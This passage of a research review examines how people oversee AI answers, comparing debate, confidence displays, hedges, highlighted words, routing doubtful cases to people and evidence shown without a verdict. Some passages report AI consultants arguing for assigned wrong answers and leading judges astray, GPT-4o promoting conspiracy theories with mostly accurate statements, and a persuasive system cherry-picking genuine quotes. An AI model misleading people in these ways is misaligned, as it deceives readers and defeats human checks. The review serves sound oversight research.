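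| Experiment | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | One AI arguing for an assigned answer | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | One AI arguing for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |

In Rahman's data, judges agreed with 62% of the right positions and 39% of the wrong ones before the single consultant defended them. Afterwards, they agreed with 84% of the right ones and 63% of the wrong ones. Their d′ barely changed (0.58 to 0.67), but c moved from about 0 to −0.66. The final rates are close to those of Si's readers who saw ordinary explanations.

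Debate seems to have made judges better at telling right positions from wrong ones, as well as more cautious. At a d′ of 0.67, a judge with the best possible criterion would be correct about 63% of the time when half the positions are wrong. Judges of debates were correct 70.1% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of at least 1.05. This is the clearest sign of improved discrimination in any of these experiments. The experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from the rebuttals, the cited sources or the chance to question both sides.

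Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 percentage points among judges with mainstream beliefs, but by only 4.7 points among sceptics, which could be due to chance. Much of the 15.2-point gap came from the consultant leading judges away from right answers. Among judges who started with the right answer and heard the consultant argue against it, only 39.5% of those with mainstream beliefs still had the right answer at the end, compared with 60.9% of sceptics.

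Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant is right only half the time. If judges responded the same way to a more accurate consultant, they would make more correct decisions with it than with debate once it was right more than about 70% of the time. This threshold is similar to the 60% and 64% for two-sided explanations. The 11 minutes spent on one claim is also far longer than Si's participants took with either an explanation or passages.

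Carro's result for debate looks larger, a rise of 16.3 points, but it is less certain. The judges' accuracy began well below 50%, and if they were guessing, changing their answers at random would move it back toward 50%. The percentages correspond to 92 judges, 53 of whom were correct after the debate. Random guessing would produce at least that many correct answers about one time in ten. The final accuracy of the two formats differed by about 9 points, which chance could also explain in groups of this size.

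In a further condition, judges read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were correct 58.4% of the time, close to the 57.6% for the question debated. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that what judges learn from a debate carries over to related questions, but the evidence is weak because the 58.4% was not significantly above chance.

Both studies suggest that debate makes people's confidence more informative. Rahman and colleagues compared judges' stated confidence with their results using the Brier score, where lower is better and always stating 50% confidence would earn 0.25. Judges of debates scored 0.231, slightly better than that baseline, while judges who heard one consultant scored 0.335, which is worse. In Carro's data, 61.3% of judges were correct after a debate, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of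 100.

Carro and colleagues also pooled judges' answers into group votes. Majority decisions were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. These votes reuse the judges' individual answers, so they are not a separate experiment. When small groups of judges discussed a debate after reading it, their accuracy did not improve (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it).

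## Showing how uncertain the AI is

Two-sided explanations and debates leave readers to work out how doubtful an answer is. An AI system can also display its uncertainty directly, for example by putting "70% confident" beside the answer, which could help readers see which answers are worth checking. Whether this helps depends on how well the displayed uncertainty corresponds to the AI's errors, and on what readers can do about an answer that looks doubtful.

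### Forms of doubt and where they come from

A percentage is the most compact way to show an AI's uncertainty. A chatbot can also hedge in words ("I'm not sure, but..."), and an interface can highlight the doubtful parts of a reply. The system can also ask the model the same question several times and show how much its answers differ.

The uncertainty estimates in these displays are made in different ways. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes methods that use the probability the model gave each word as it wrote, ask the model to rate its own confidence, or compare its repeated answers to the same question.

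Neither word probabilities nor agreement between repeated answers directly measures the chance that an answer is right. A word may have a low probability only because another word would have done as well, such as "large" instead of "big". Asking a model the same question several times shows how consistent its answers are. Semantic entropy measures this consistency by comparing the meanings of the answers, so that two wordings of the same answer don't count as disagreement. But a model that has learned a false fact will probably repeat it every time, and the agreement will make the wrong answer look certain.

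### Calibration and why it isn't enough

Calibration is how closely an AI's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For example, a well-calibrated AI is right about 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence.

Suppose an AI's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it states 70% for each of 100 answers, 30 are wrong, but the number doesn't help the reader find them because it is the same for every answer. If it instead states 90% for 50 answers and 60% for the other 50, 5 of the first group and 20 of the second are wrong, so the reader can find most of the errors by checking the second group.

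| Stated confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 5 |
| 60% | 30 | 20 |

A reader with no knowledge of the subject can accept only the 90% answers, and so accept 45 of the 75 right ones (H = 0.60) and 5 of the 25 wrong ones (F = 0.20), which gives a d′ of about 1.1. If the same AI stated 75% for all 100 answers, it would be just as well calibrated, but d′ would fall to zero. Displaying confidence therefore improves discrimination only as far as the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

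Even a useful display may not lead to more correct decisions. The reader in the example makes 65 correct decisions (45 acceptances and 20 rejections), while a reader who ignored the numbers and accepted everything would make 75. The answers marked 60% are more likely to be right than wrong, so rejecting them all avoids 20 errors but loses 30 right answers. Rejecting them is better only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. In general, if accepting a wrong answer does k times as much harm, the reader should accept an answer when its confidence is above k/(1 + k), which is 50% for k = 1 and 90% for k = 9.

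### How well a model's confidence separates right from wrong

Researchers often measure this separation with the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, it is 0.70, counting ties as half.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published values for factual questions and found that most lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. These models predate the leading systems of 2026, so the values may not hold for those systems.

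Yona and colleagues also simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and declines to answer when its confidence is low. With an AUC of 0.71, the model could cut its error rate to 5% only by withholding 52% of its right answers. It would still withhold about 28% of them at an AUC of 0.85, and would need an AUC of about 0.95 to withhold less than 5%. They conjecture that models may never separate truths from errors perfectly. This is hard to test because poor results with today's methods don't show that better methods are impossible.

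Most of those values come from signals that researchers extract from a model, but chatbot users see only what the model writes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, cite evidence that asking a model for its confidence works less well than reading the probabilities it computes. Earlier studies also found that models' spontaneous hedges and assurances were poorly calibrated. Yona and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that found reasoning models express their confidence better, but also others that found longer reasoning led to more factual errors and made models less likely to decline questions they couldn't answer.

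Models also differ in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and people's knowledge of their own abilities, describes a study of fact-checking in several languages in which smaller models expressed more confidence but were less accurate. People who switch chatbots therefore can't assume that an answer given with the same phrase is equally likely to be right.

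### People can follow a percentage without deciding better

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested a confidence score that the researchers had found to be well calibrated. The 72 participants used eight facts, such as age and occupation, to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000. They made their own prediction, then chose between it and an AI's. Half of them also saw the AI's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. Each participant judged 40 cases, spread evenly over five bands of AI confidence from 50% to 100%, and earned 5 cents for a right prediction or lost 2 cents for a wrong one.

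Without the AI's confidence score, participants switched to its prediction about equally often at every level of confidence. With the score, they switched much more often when the AI was more than 80% confident. Zhang and colleagues call this trust calibration, because people's trust followed the AI's reliability. But the score did not make final predictions more accurate.

They suggest this is because people and the AI found the same cases hard. The AI was right 75% of the time, compared with 65% for participants working alone, and it did better in every confidence band. When the AI was unsure, participants had no better answer of their own, and when it was sure, they mostly agreed with it already.

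When a question has two options, a calibrated AI that picks the likelier one is always at least 50% sure of its choice, so its confidence alone never gives the reader a reason to pick the other. For that, the reader needs separate knowledge that is more reliable than the AI's on that question, or time to acquire it. Displayed confidence might therefore help people whose errors differ from the AI's. Zhang and colleagues propose this but didn't find such a benefit, even when participants were told they had a fact the AI lacked. However, 36 people saw the AI's confidence and 36 didn't, so the experiment could have missed a gain of a few percentage points.

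Instead of the confidence score, nine people in a second experiment saw a chart of how much each fact had contributed to the AI's prediction. They switched about equally often whether the AI was sure or not. Nine people are too few to rule out a benefit, but the result suggests that readers don't easily infer an AI's confidence from its reasons. Cohen's participants, who saw probabilities in place of explanations, recovered from more errors on visual puzzles but fewer on logic questions.

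### Hedges in words

Hedging phrases are less precise than percentages, but people broadly agree on which ones express more confidence. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people assigned probabilities to such phrases. The researchers attached the phrases to unverifiable statements so that participants' beliefs about the facts would not affect their answers. On average, participants gave higher probabilities to phrases that expressed more confidence.

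A few words can make people ignore an answer almost entirely. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% and "I am certain it's" 96%. The rates come in steps of 4 points, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. Small differences between phrases therefore mean little, but the gap between 4% and 96% is far too large to be chance.

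*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges on harder questions in an experiment with 404 people. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. One group had no AI, and the other three saw replies from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half of the questions. In one of these three groups, half of the replies contained a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."). In another, half contained a general hedge ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). The third saw no hedges.

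People who saw first-person hedges were less confident in the system's answers, agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly than people who saw no hedges. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Kim and colleagues attributed the gain to less overreliance on wrong answers, though people still accepted some of these. General hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better, because the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

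The hedges in this experiment were as common on right answers as on wrong ones, so they carried no information about which answers to reject. They could still have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones by prompting them to look further. Or they may only have made people warier, which can raise accuracy when an AI is wrong as often as this one was.

### Wording matched to the model's confidence

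A hedge should be more useful if it appears when the model is unsure. Steyvers and colleagues studied this with 301 people, who each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

In the first experiment, participants read the models' normal explanations. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and their estimates barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence separated them better, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. If the bell curves of signal detection theory apply, d′ was about 0.3 to 0.4 for people and 0.9 to 1.1 for the models. The models' internal confidence contained information about their errors that the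 explanations didn't convey.

The choice of questions accounts for part of the overestimation. The researchers selected questions to cover all levels of model confidence evenly, which left the models right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone who expected a chatbot to do as well as usual would have overestimated its accuracy for that reason alone.

The second experiment varied the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and the length of the explanation. People's estimates followed the wording closely. They also rose with length, but longer text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations, typically about 100 words, and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and the statement of confidence, which took nine words.

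Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is a simulation, because no participant used a system whose wording matched its confidence throughout. It could understate the benefit, since people who saw reliable hedges every day might learn to pay more attention to them.

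However, the matched wording did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions. Across those experiments, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. As in the census experiment, people could recognise a doubtful answer but had nothing better to replace it with. Good hedges may help more outside such experiments, where people can look the answer up or ask somebody who knows.

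### Highlighted words and steps

Highlighting could show readers which part of a reply most needs checking. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared highlighting with two other ways of reducing overreliance. The 400 participants each answered two logic questions from the law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone first, then answered again after seeing advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes wrong.

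One group saw ordinary advice with an explanation. For a second group, the researchers coloured words to which GPT-4o had given a low probability, pink below about 61% and red below about 37%. A third group saw a fixed reminder to verify the advice, and a fourth saw reasoning that led to an answer without stating it. The table covers the logic questions where the person's first answer differed from the advice. Its last two columns are calculated from the rates.

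| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Advice with doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 0.36 | +0.13 |
| Advice with a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Reasoning without a stated answer | 58% | 63% | 0.53 | +0.06 |

Highlighting mainly made people warier. They rejected significantly more of the wrong advice and followed less of the right advice, though the second drop could be due to chance. At these rates, highlighting leads to more correct decisions about the advice only if less than about 56% of the advice that contradicts the reader is right. Highlighting also lowered, from 47% to 30%, the share of people who fully adopted advice that would have improved their jar estimates.

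Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance as the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. This ratio rises when people become warier, even if d′ stays the same. By this measure, the reminder was the only display that significantly improved reliance, and only on the logic questions (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence that reminders work. The tests appear to be one-sided, because two groups with identical rates get a p-value of 0.5, and a two-sided test would roughly double the 0.04. Each d′ in the table also has a margin of error of about 0.4. The reminder is the same on every answer, so any real benefit would have to come from readers checking more carefully.

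People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had decided correctly. On the logic questions, participants became more confident after following wrong advice or rejecting right advice than after deciding correctly. When each group was analyzed separately, this difference was significant only for people who saw highlighting. That group also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw ordinary advice did.

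Villavicencio and colleagues found a different effect of highlighting. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with replies from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were right. Every group got the same replies. One group saw only the reply, and another also saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw the reply broken into a claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth saw uncertain words shaded in red and could look up the value for each word.

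Word-level shading increased agreement with the AI, whereas highlighting had reduced reliance in Bo's study. The bar and the argument diagram didn't increase agreement, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also did less outside checking, such as searching the web or opening links. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

Several differences between the two highlighting experiments could explain their conflicting results. Bo's participants gave an answer before seeing the AI's advice, and every page with advice included a reminder of what the colours meant. Villavicencio's participants saw the AI's reply before answering and could adjust how much shading the interface displayed. They may have been reassured when most of a reply had no strong shading, but a model can assign high probability to every word of a false claim.

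More detail, as in the argument diagram, may not encourage checking. A reader who sees a percentage for each step may feel that the system has already done the checking. The experiment can't show whether the level of detail caused this, because the displays also differed in layout and in how the researchers obtained the estimates.

### What a hedge costs

Hedging a right answer may lead the reader to reject it. In the invented example, a chatbot might begin each of its 60% answers with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". If people relied on those answers 4% of the time, as they did in the trivia task, they would avoid nearly all of the 20 errors but also lose about 29 of the 30 right answers. Wording that conveyed the 60% figure more accurately would lose fewer right answers but let more errors through.

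Yona and colleagues argue that an uncertain model should hedge instead of refusing to answer, because the reader can then keep the information as a hypothesis. They want each hedge to reflect the model's own uncertainty about that answer, so that "I am uncertain" means the model might answer differently if asked again. They consider this achievable because it depends only on the model's internal state, not on whether the answer is true. Their reasoning about the model is sound, but they assume that readers will treat a hedged answer as a hypothesis worth checking. Readers who ignore hedged answers would gain no more from them than from a refusal.

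Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants' confidence in their own judgements also followed the confidence that an AI expressed, and the effect lasted after they stopped using the AI. Immediate feedback on their answers reduced the effect but didn't remove it. A person who works with an overconfident AI may therefore become less likely to question their own errors as well as the AI's.

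Hedges also don't help with errors that a model makes with high confidence. Yona and colleagues call these honest mistakes and expect that only better knowledge will remove them. Showing a confidence score could make them harder to catch, because Zhang's participants followed the AI more readily when they saw a high score than when they saw none. In the invented example, five of the 25 wrong answers have a score of 90%, and a reader who has learned that this score is usually reliable has little reason to check them.

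## Showing evidence without the AI's verdict

A hedge or a confidence score helps readers judge an answer, but they still see the answer. An AI system can instead search for relevant material and show readers the most useful passages without its own verdict, so they have to decide for themselves what the passages show. Si's passages group saw evidence without a verdict, although an ordinary search program chose the passages. Its members agreed with GPT-3.5's wrong verdicts less often than readers of explanations did.

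Under the cost-benefit rule, hiding the verdict removes the easiest option, which is to accept the verdict without reading the evidence. It also helps when the AI found good sources but misread them, because the evidence is still useful even though the verdict is wrong. It helps much less when the AI searched badly, because the evidence itself is poor. The drawback is that readers also have to work through the answers the AI got right, which are usually the majority.

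### Sending doubtful cases to people

That drawback shrinks if people review only the cases where the AI is unsure. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind combined the two ideas. They took 1,918 sentences from replies Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters had checked each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

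The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained on human-written examples. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotes, explained whether each claim held up and called the sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded runs in the wrong format and took the most common verdict. They used the share of remaining runs that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence, which matched its accuracy fairly well.

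The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 crowdworkers who rated the same sentences without AI help were individually right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time (84.7% in the paper's appendix). The researchers kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and used the crowdworkers' majority vote for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the crowdworkers 71.3%. The combination was right 89.3% of the time overall, significantly more often than the AI alone.

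The size of the gain follows from a short formula. If s is the share of cases that go to people, h their accuracy on those cases and a the AI's accuracy on them, then

gain = s × (h − a)

Here s is 280/1,918, or 14.6%, so the gain is 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 percentage points. Sending more sentences to people would have raised s but soon made h − a negative, because the AI was correct on about 92% of the other 1,638 sentences.

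Routing also leaves the AI's confident errors uncorrected. Only about 111 of the AI's roughly 236 wrong verdicts were among the 280 doubtful sentences. Nobody reviewed the other 125, so even perfect reviewers could not have raised overall accuracy above about 93.5%. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which probably makes the gain look slightly larger than it would be on new sentences.

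### Nine kinds of help

On the 280 doubtful sentences, people did better than the AI, so it wasn't obvious that the AI could help them. Jain and colleagues tested whether it could with ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked alone. Eight groups each saw a different selection from the AI's output, which could include its search results, the quotes it had selected, its reasoning about each claim, its verdicts, and its confidence. The last group saw a debate, with one complete output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not. Every display warned that the AI could be wrong.

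The table shows how often raters were correct on sentences the AI judged correctly and on sentences it judged incorrectly, including when raters did not see the AI's verdict. Whenever raters saw the selected quotes, they could also see the search results.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
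| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% (significant gain) | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Quotes and reasoning, with or without confidence | Significant gain | Slightly lower, not significant |
| Verdict only | Significant gain | Slightly lower, not significant |
| Verdict and confidence | Significant gain | Significant loss |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% (significant gain) | About 45% (significant loss) |
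| Quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% (significant gain) | Significant loss |
| Debate | No significant change | No significant change |

The 45% is calculated from the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. These raters did best where the AI was right and did worse than chance on the sentences it got wrong.

Three displays caused clear overreliance, and all three included the AI's verdict. Jain and colleagues conclude that people over-rely when a verdict comes with something else, such as reasoning or a confidence score. But the smallest statistically significant loss was almost the same size as the largest non-significant one, so the experiment doesn't show that a verdict on its own is safe.

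Selected quotes were the only help that improved accuracy where the AI was right without lowering it where the AI was wrong. The rates at which raters agreed with the AI's verdicts, whether or not they saw them, give two standard measures. d′ measures how well raters told right verdicts from wrong ones, and c becomes more negative as they lean toward agreeing. Without help, d′ was about 0.85 and c was −0.13. With quotes, d′ was about 1.18 and c was −0.23, so raters judged better and leaned only slightly more toward the AI's side. With quotes, reasoning and verdicts, d′ was about 0.95 and c was −0.60, the familiar pattern in which people accept the AI's verdicts more readily but judge them little better.

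At these rates, people make more correct decisions with quotes alone than with the AI's whole argument if its verdicts are right less than about 74% of the time. The routing deliberately picked sentences on which the AI was right only 60.5% of the time. On a random selection, where it was right 87.7% of the time, people would probably have scored higher with the whole argument than with quotes alone, and higher still by accepting every verdict. Evidence without a verdict therefore suits doubtful cases, which routing can select.

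Search results alone did not help, although raters took longest with them. The AI seems to have helped by selecting a few short quotes. Debate also did not help, with 64.9% of ratings correct compared with 67.3% without help. The researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides, and its two outputs together were twice as long as the next longest display, so many raters may have ignored them. Judges in Rahman's experiment could question the debaters and spent about 11 minutes on each claim.

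The overall gain from quotes was 6 percentage points, from 67.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). That would be good evidence if someone had predicted this one result in advance, but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the baseline. If none of them worked, there would still be roughly a one in five chance that at least one would do this well. Quotes were significantly better than only two of the other eight displays, the debate and the verdict with confidence.

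Money did not remove the overreliance. In further groups, raters could earn an extra hour's pay for every hour in which at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Those without help did better on the sentences the AI had got wrong (67.1% compared with 61.4%), but those who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on these sentences than people working alone. In the maze experiments, a larger reward did reduce acceptance of wrong answers. Extra effort may help less with web pages because a careful reader can still miss a wrong interpretation, whereas anyone who looks closely at a maze can see that a path crosses a wall.

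### The gain that faded with practice

The researchers ran the quotes display again with 264 people so they could combine several votes per sentence. On the 280 doubtful sentences, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes were right 84.5% of the time. Using these majority votes for the doubtful sentences and the AI's answers for the rest gave 91.3% accuracy overall, compared with 89.3% for unassisted majorities and 87.7% for the AI alone.

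The comparison between 91.3% and 89.3% somewhat disadvantages the unassisted raters, because they took part in the first experiment, when the task was new, while the later experiment was open to everyone from the earlier ones. In a third round, Jain and colleagues recruited from the same pool and included a new unassisted group. This group was right on 74.1% of the doubtful sentences, compared with 67.3% for the previous unassisted group, and did about as well as the earlier raters who had seen quotes. Combined with the AI, the new group's majorities reached 90.3%, and those of raters with quotes reached 90.5%. The benefit of quotes over unassisted raters with similar experience was therefore 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

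Most of the apparent gain from 89.3% to 91.3% may therefore reflect practice. Scores may also have risen because people who were good at the task were more likely to come back. In either case, the quotes probably saved inexperienced raters from searching badly, and more skilled raters no longer needed that help. Showing the AI's full output with its confidence became harmful overall, lowering individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

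Routing the sentences the AI was unsure about to people worked more reliably than any kind of assistance. It was more accurate than the AI alone in every round, whether or not people had assistance, because people remained more accurate than the AI on those sentences.

### When people read evidence and when they read explanations

Raters in Jain's experiment could read the quotes, usually a couple of sentences each, without opening anything. Chatbots more often provide links. According to Warren and colleagues, people in earlier studies clicked on only 10% to 28% of the sources offered, and on about 7% in one study of health questions. In their own experiment, where two documents opened inside the same window, 64% of participants opened both for every claim.

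Easy access probably explains part of that difference. But the AI's explanations also referred to the documents by number, participants may have taken fact-checking more seriously than trivia, and they were told in the instructions that the evidence was reasonably reliable.

Warren and colleagues showed the AI's verdict to every participant, so they did not test what happens without it. But after each decision, they asked participants which information they had used. The table gives the share of decisions for which participants named each source.

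| What participants saw | Documents | Explanation | AI's verdict | AI's certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement of the verdict and certainty | 67.8% | 34.4% | 37.5% | 34.8% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 71.0% | 61.4% | 45.8% | 31.0% |
| Explanation of the AI's uncertainty | 64.8% | 59.5% | 40.0% | 27.1% |

Participants with explanations opened fewer documents than those without, but they named the documents about as often. Their self-reports therefore did not reflect the drop in reading. Someone who has read one document with the help of a summary can honestly say that they used the evidence, but they are less likely to notice what the summary left out.

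Participants used explanations somewhat more when the AI was right (55.5% of decisions) than when it was wrong (48.1%). In their comments, some described explanations as summaries that were useful when they matched the documents and suspicious when they did not. People who trusted the AI more tended to use the explanations more (r = 0.26) and the documents less (r = −0.29). These correlations are weak, and the causation could run in either direction, since reading a document that contradicted the AI would lower trust in it. But they suggest that the people who would benefit most from checking the evidence are the least inclined to check it.

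### Two likely answers, or smaller questions

Some tasks have no documents to show, so researchers have looked for other ways to help people without just giving them a verdict. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested two of them on questions about expert knowledge, factual search, long texts and deception. Jain also led this project, which used GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. The AI answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, while the majority answer among crowdworkers was correct on 49.9%.

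Routing barely raised accuracy here, to 69.3%. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain that small. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect router would have reached about 78%. The AI's confidence was a poor way to identify those questions, and on deception it was no better than guessing.

The researchers then selected the questions on which the AI was least confident, 122 of them in the final test. One kind of help showed people the two answers the AI rated most likely, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI's answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Given the group sizes, these gains amount to about eight more correct answers out of 46 and four more out of 76.

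Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, but people were no worse at correcting the AI's errors than they were without help. A more cautious reading is that the display helped people accept the AI's right answers but did little to help them spot its wrong ones. With so few questions, even the difference between the two gains is uncertain. The researchers also noticed that people tended to settle on the first suggestion and dismiss the second, even when the second was right.

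The other kind of help was subtask delegation. GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, about nine on average, answered them, and marked any it was less than 80% confident about for a person to answer. It then combined all the answers into one. The gains did not depend on whether the AI had originally been right, but they varied greatly by subject. Accuracy rose by 10 points on factual searches, 25 on long texts and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. It fell by about 42 points on graduate-level science questions and did not change on deception. Each figure comes from about 15 questions on average, so a single question can change it a lot.

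The method may have failed on deception because, when a conversation was about gardening, the AI produced subtasks about gardening advice and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. The gain on long texts is also less encouraging than it seems, since only 0.5% of the subtasks there went to people. Nearly all the improvement must have come from the AI working in smaller steps, or from people overriding answers it had been confident about.

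It is also unclear why subtask delegation lacked the asymmetry. The paper's explanation is that participants did not see the AI's answers, but in its description of the method, they saw the AI's proposed answers and could change them.

### The follow-up on AI safety tasks

A larger study in October 2026, again led by Jain, did not reproduce the better result for subtasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The questions came from eight collections and included whether a robot's plan is dangerous and whether an AI system is lying. For each question, the researchers took the most common answer among three people. Without help, these groups were right 62.5% of the time, while Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models, was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of all the questions, the groups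 were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a system that always chose the correct answer when either had it would have reached 78.0%.

Some groups saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Others worked through subtasks with a Gemini model. For each kind of help, the table compares assisted and unassisted answers to the same questions. The figures for questions the AI got right are calculated from the gains and overall rates in the paper.

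| Help | Correct overall | Correct where the AI was right | Correct where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with Sonnet) | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| Three candidates from Sonnet | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| None (compared with Gemini) | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| Subtasks with Gemini | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

Both kinds of help made people much less likely to correct the AI's errors. Subtasks still raised overall accuracy, so the average alone would make them look like a success. The loss matters most where an error is dangerous. People working alone recognised 89.7% of the unsafe robot plans, while those who saw three candidates recognised 81.2% and those who worked through subtasks recognised 84.9%.

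Shi and colleagues tried to avoid steering people toward the AI's favourite answer by shuffling the candidates and leaving out its confidence. Even so, when the AI's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about lying and 16% on questions about people's preferences in conversations. Picking at random from the three candidates would have been right a third of the time. The order of the list can't explain this, so the AI's first choice was probably more plausible in itself, came with a more convincing rationale, or both.

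On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, leaving people nothing to answer in 86.5% of the sessions. They mostly reviewed its verdicts on individual subtasks instead of one verdict on the whole question.

These comparisons have two weaknesses. The researchers recruited the groups separately and have no record of assigning people to them at random. They also sorted questions by whether a standalone version of the model had answered them correctly, and on two collections that version could search the web but the assistant people worked with could not. On one of those collections, a set of factual searches, accuracy with three candidates fell by 26.3 points, and the weaker assistant may explain some of that loss. Routing did no better than in the May study. Even with the most successful rule for each of 260 combinations of data and confidence measures,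 it scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

Shi and colleagues recommend evidence without a verdict as a promising next step, citing Jain's result, but they did not test it.

### Limits of evidence without a verdict

Evidence can favour the AI's verdict even when the verdict is hidden. In Jain's experiment, the quotes came from one of the runs that had reached the AI's majority verdict, and each quote had to support a point in reasoning that raters didn't see, so the verdict could have influenced which quotes they read. On average, this did no measurable harm, since raters with quotes did no worse than unassisted ones where the AI was wrong. But the AI had been trained to find the truth. A system designed to persuade could choose genuine quotes that favour one side, just as GPT-4o could still promote conspiracy theories with mostly accurate statements. Warren and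 colleagues raise the risk of such cherry-picking but did not test it.

The way people judge evidence could make this easier. The documents in that experiment did not name their sources, so participants tried to guess how reliable they were from the format, the language and especially the presence of statistics. Some found numbers credible in themselves. A document can also contain its own verdict. For a claim about whether windmills ever generate as much energy as it takes to build them, one document stated that the claim misrepresented a professor's words. A reader who agrees with such a document may just be trusting a fact-checker instead of the AI, which is often sensible but is not the same as weighing the evidence.

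Reading the evidence also takes time. In Jain's experiments, raters were slower with every kind of help than when working alone, and quotes slowed them more than some displays that included a verdict. In the 264-person experiment, raters completed 14.8 ratings per hour, about one every four minutes. At five ratings per sentence, reviewing the 280 doubtful sentences would take about 95 hours and produce about 67 more correct verdicts than the AI alone. That time may be worthwhile when checking an AI system before release, but hardly anyone would spend four minutes checking one sentence of an ordinary chatbot reply.

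The approach also needs a source to quote. It suits claims that a published source can settle, and quotes could also come from a long document or a record of an AI system's actions. Many tasks in Shi's study, such as judging which of two replies somebody would prefer, have no source like this. When the task is to spot deception, an assistant could quote suspicious lines from a transcript, but a reader who sees only those lines can easily guess the verdict.
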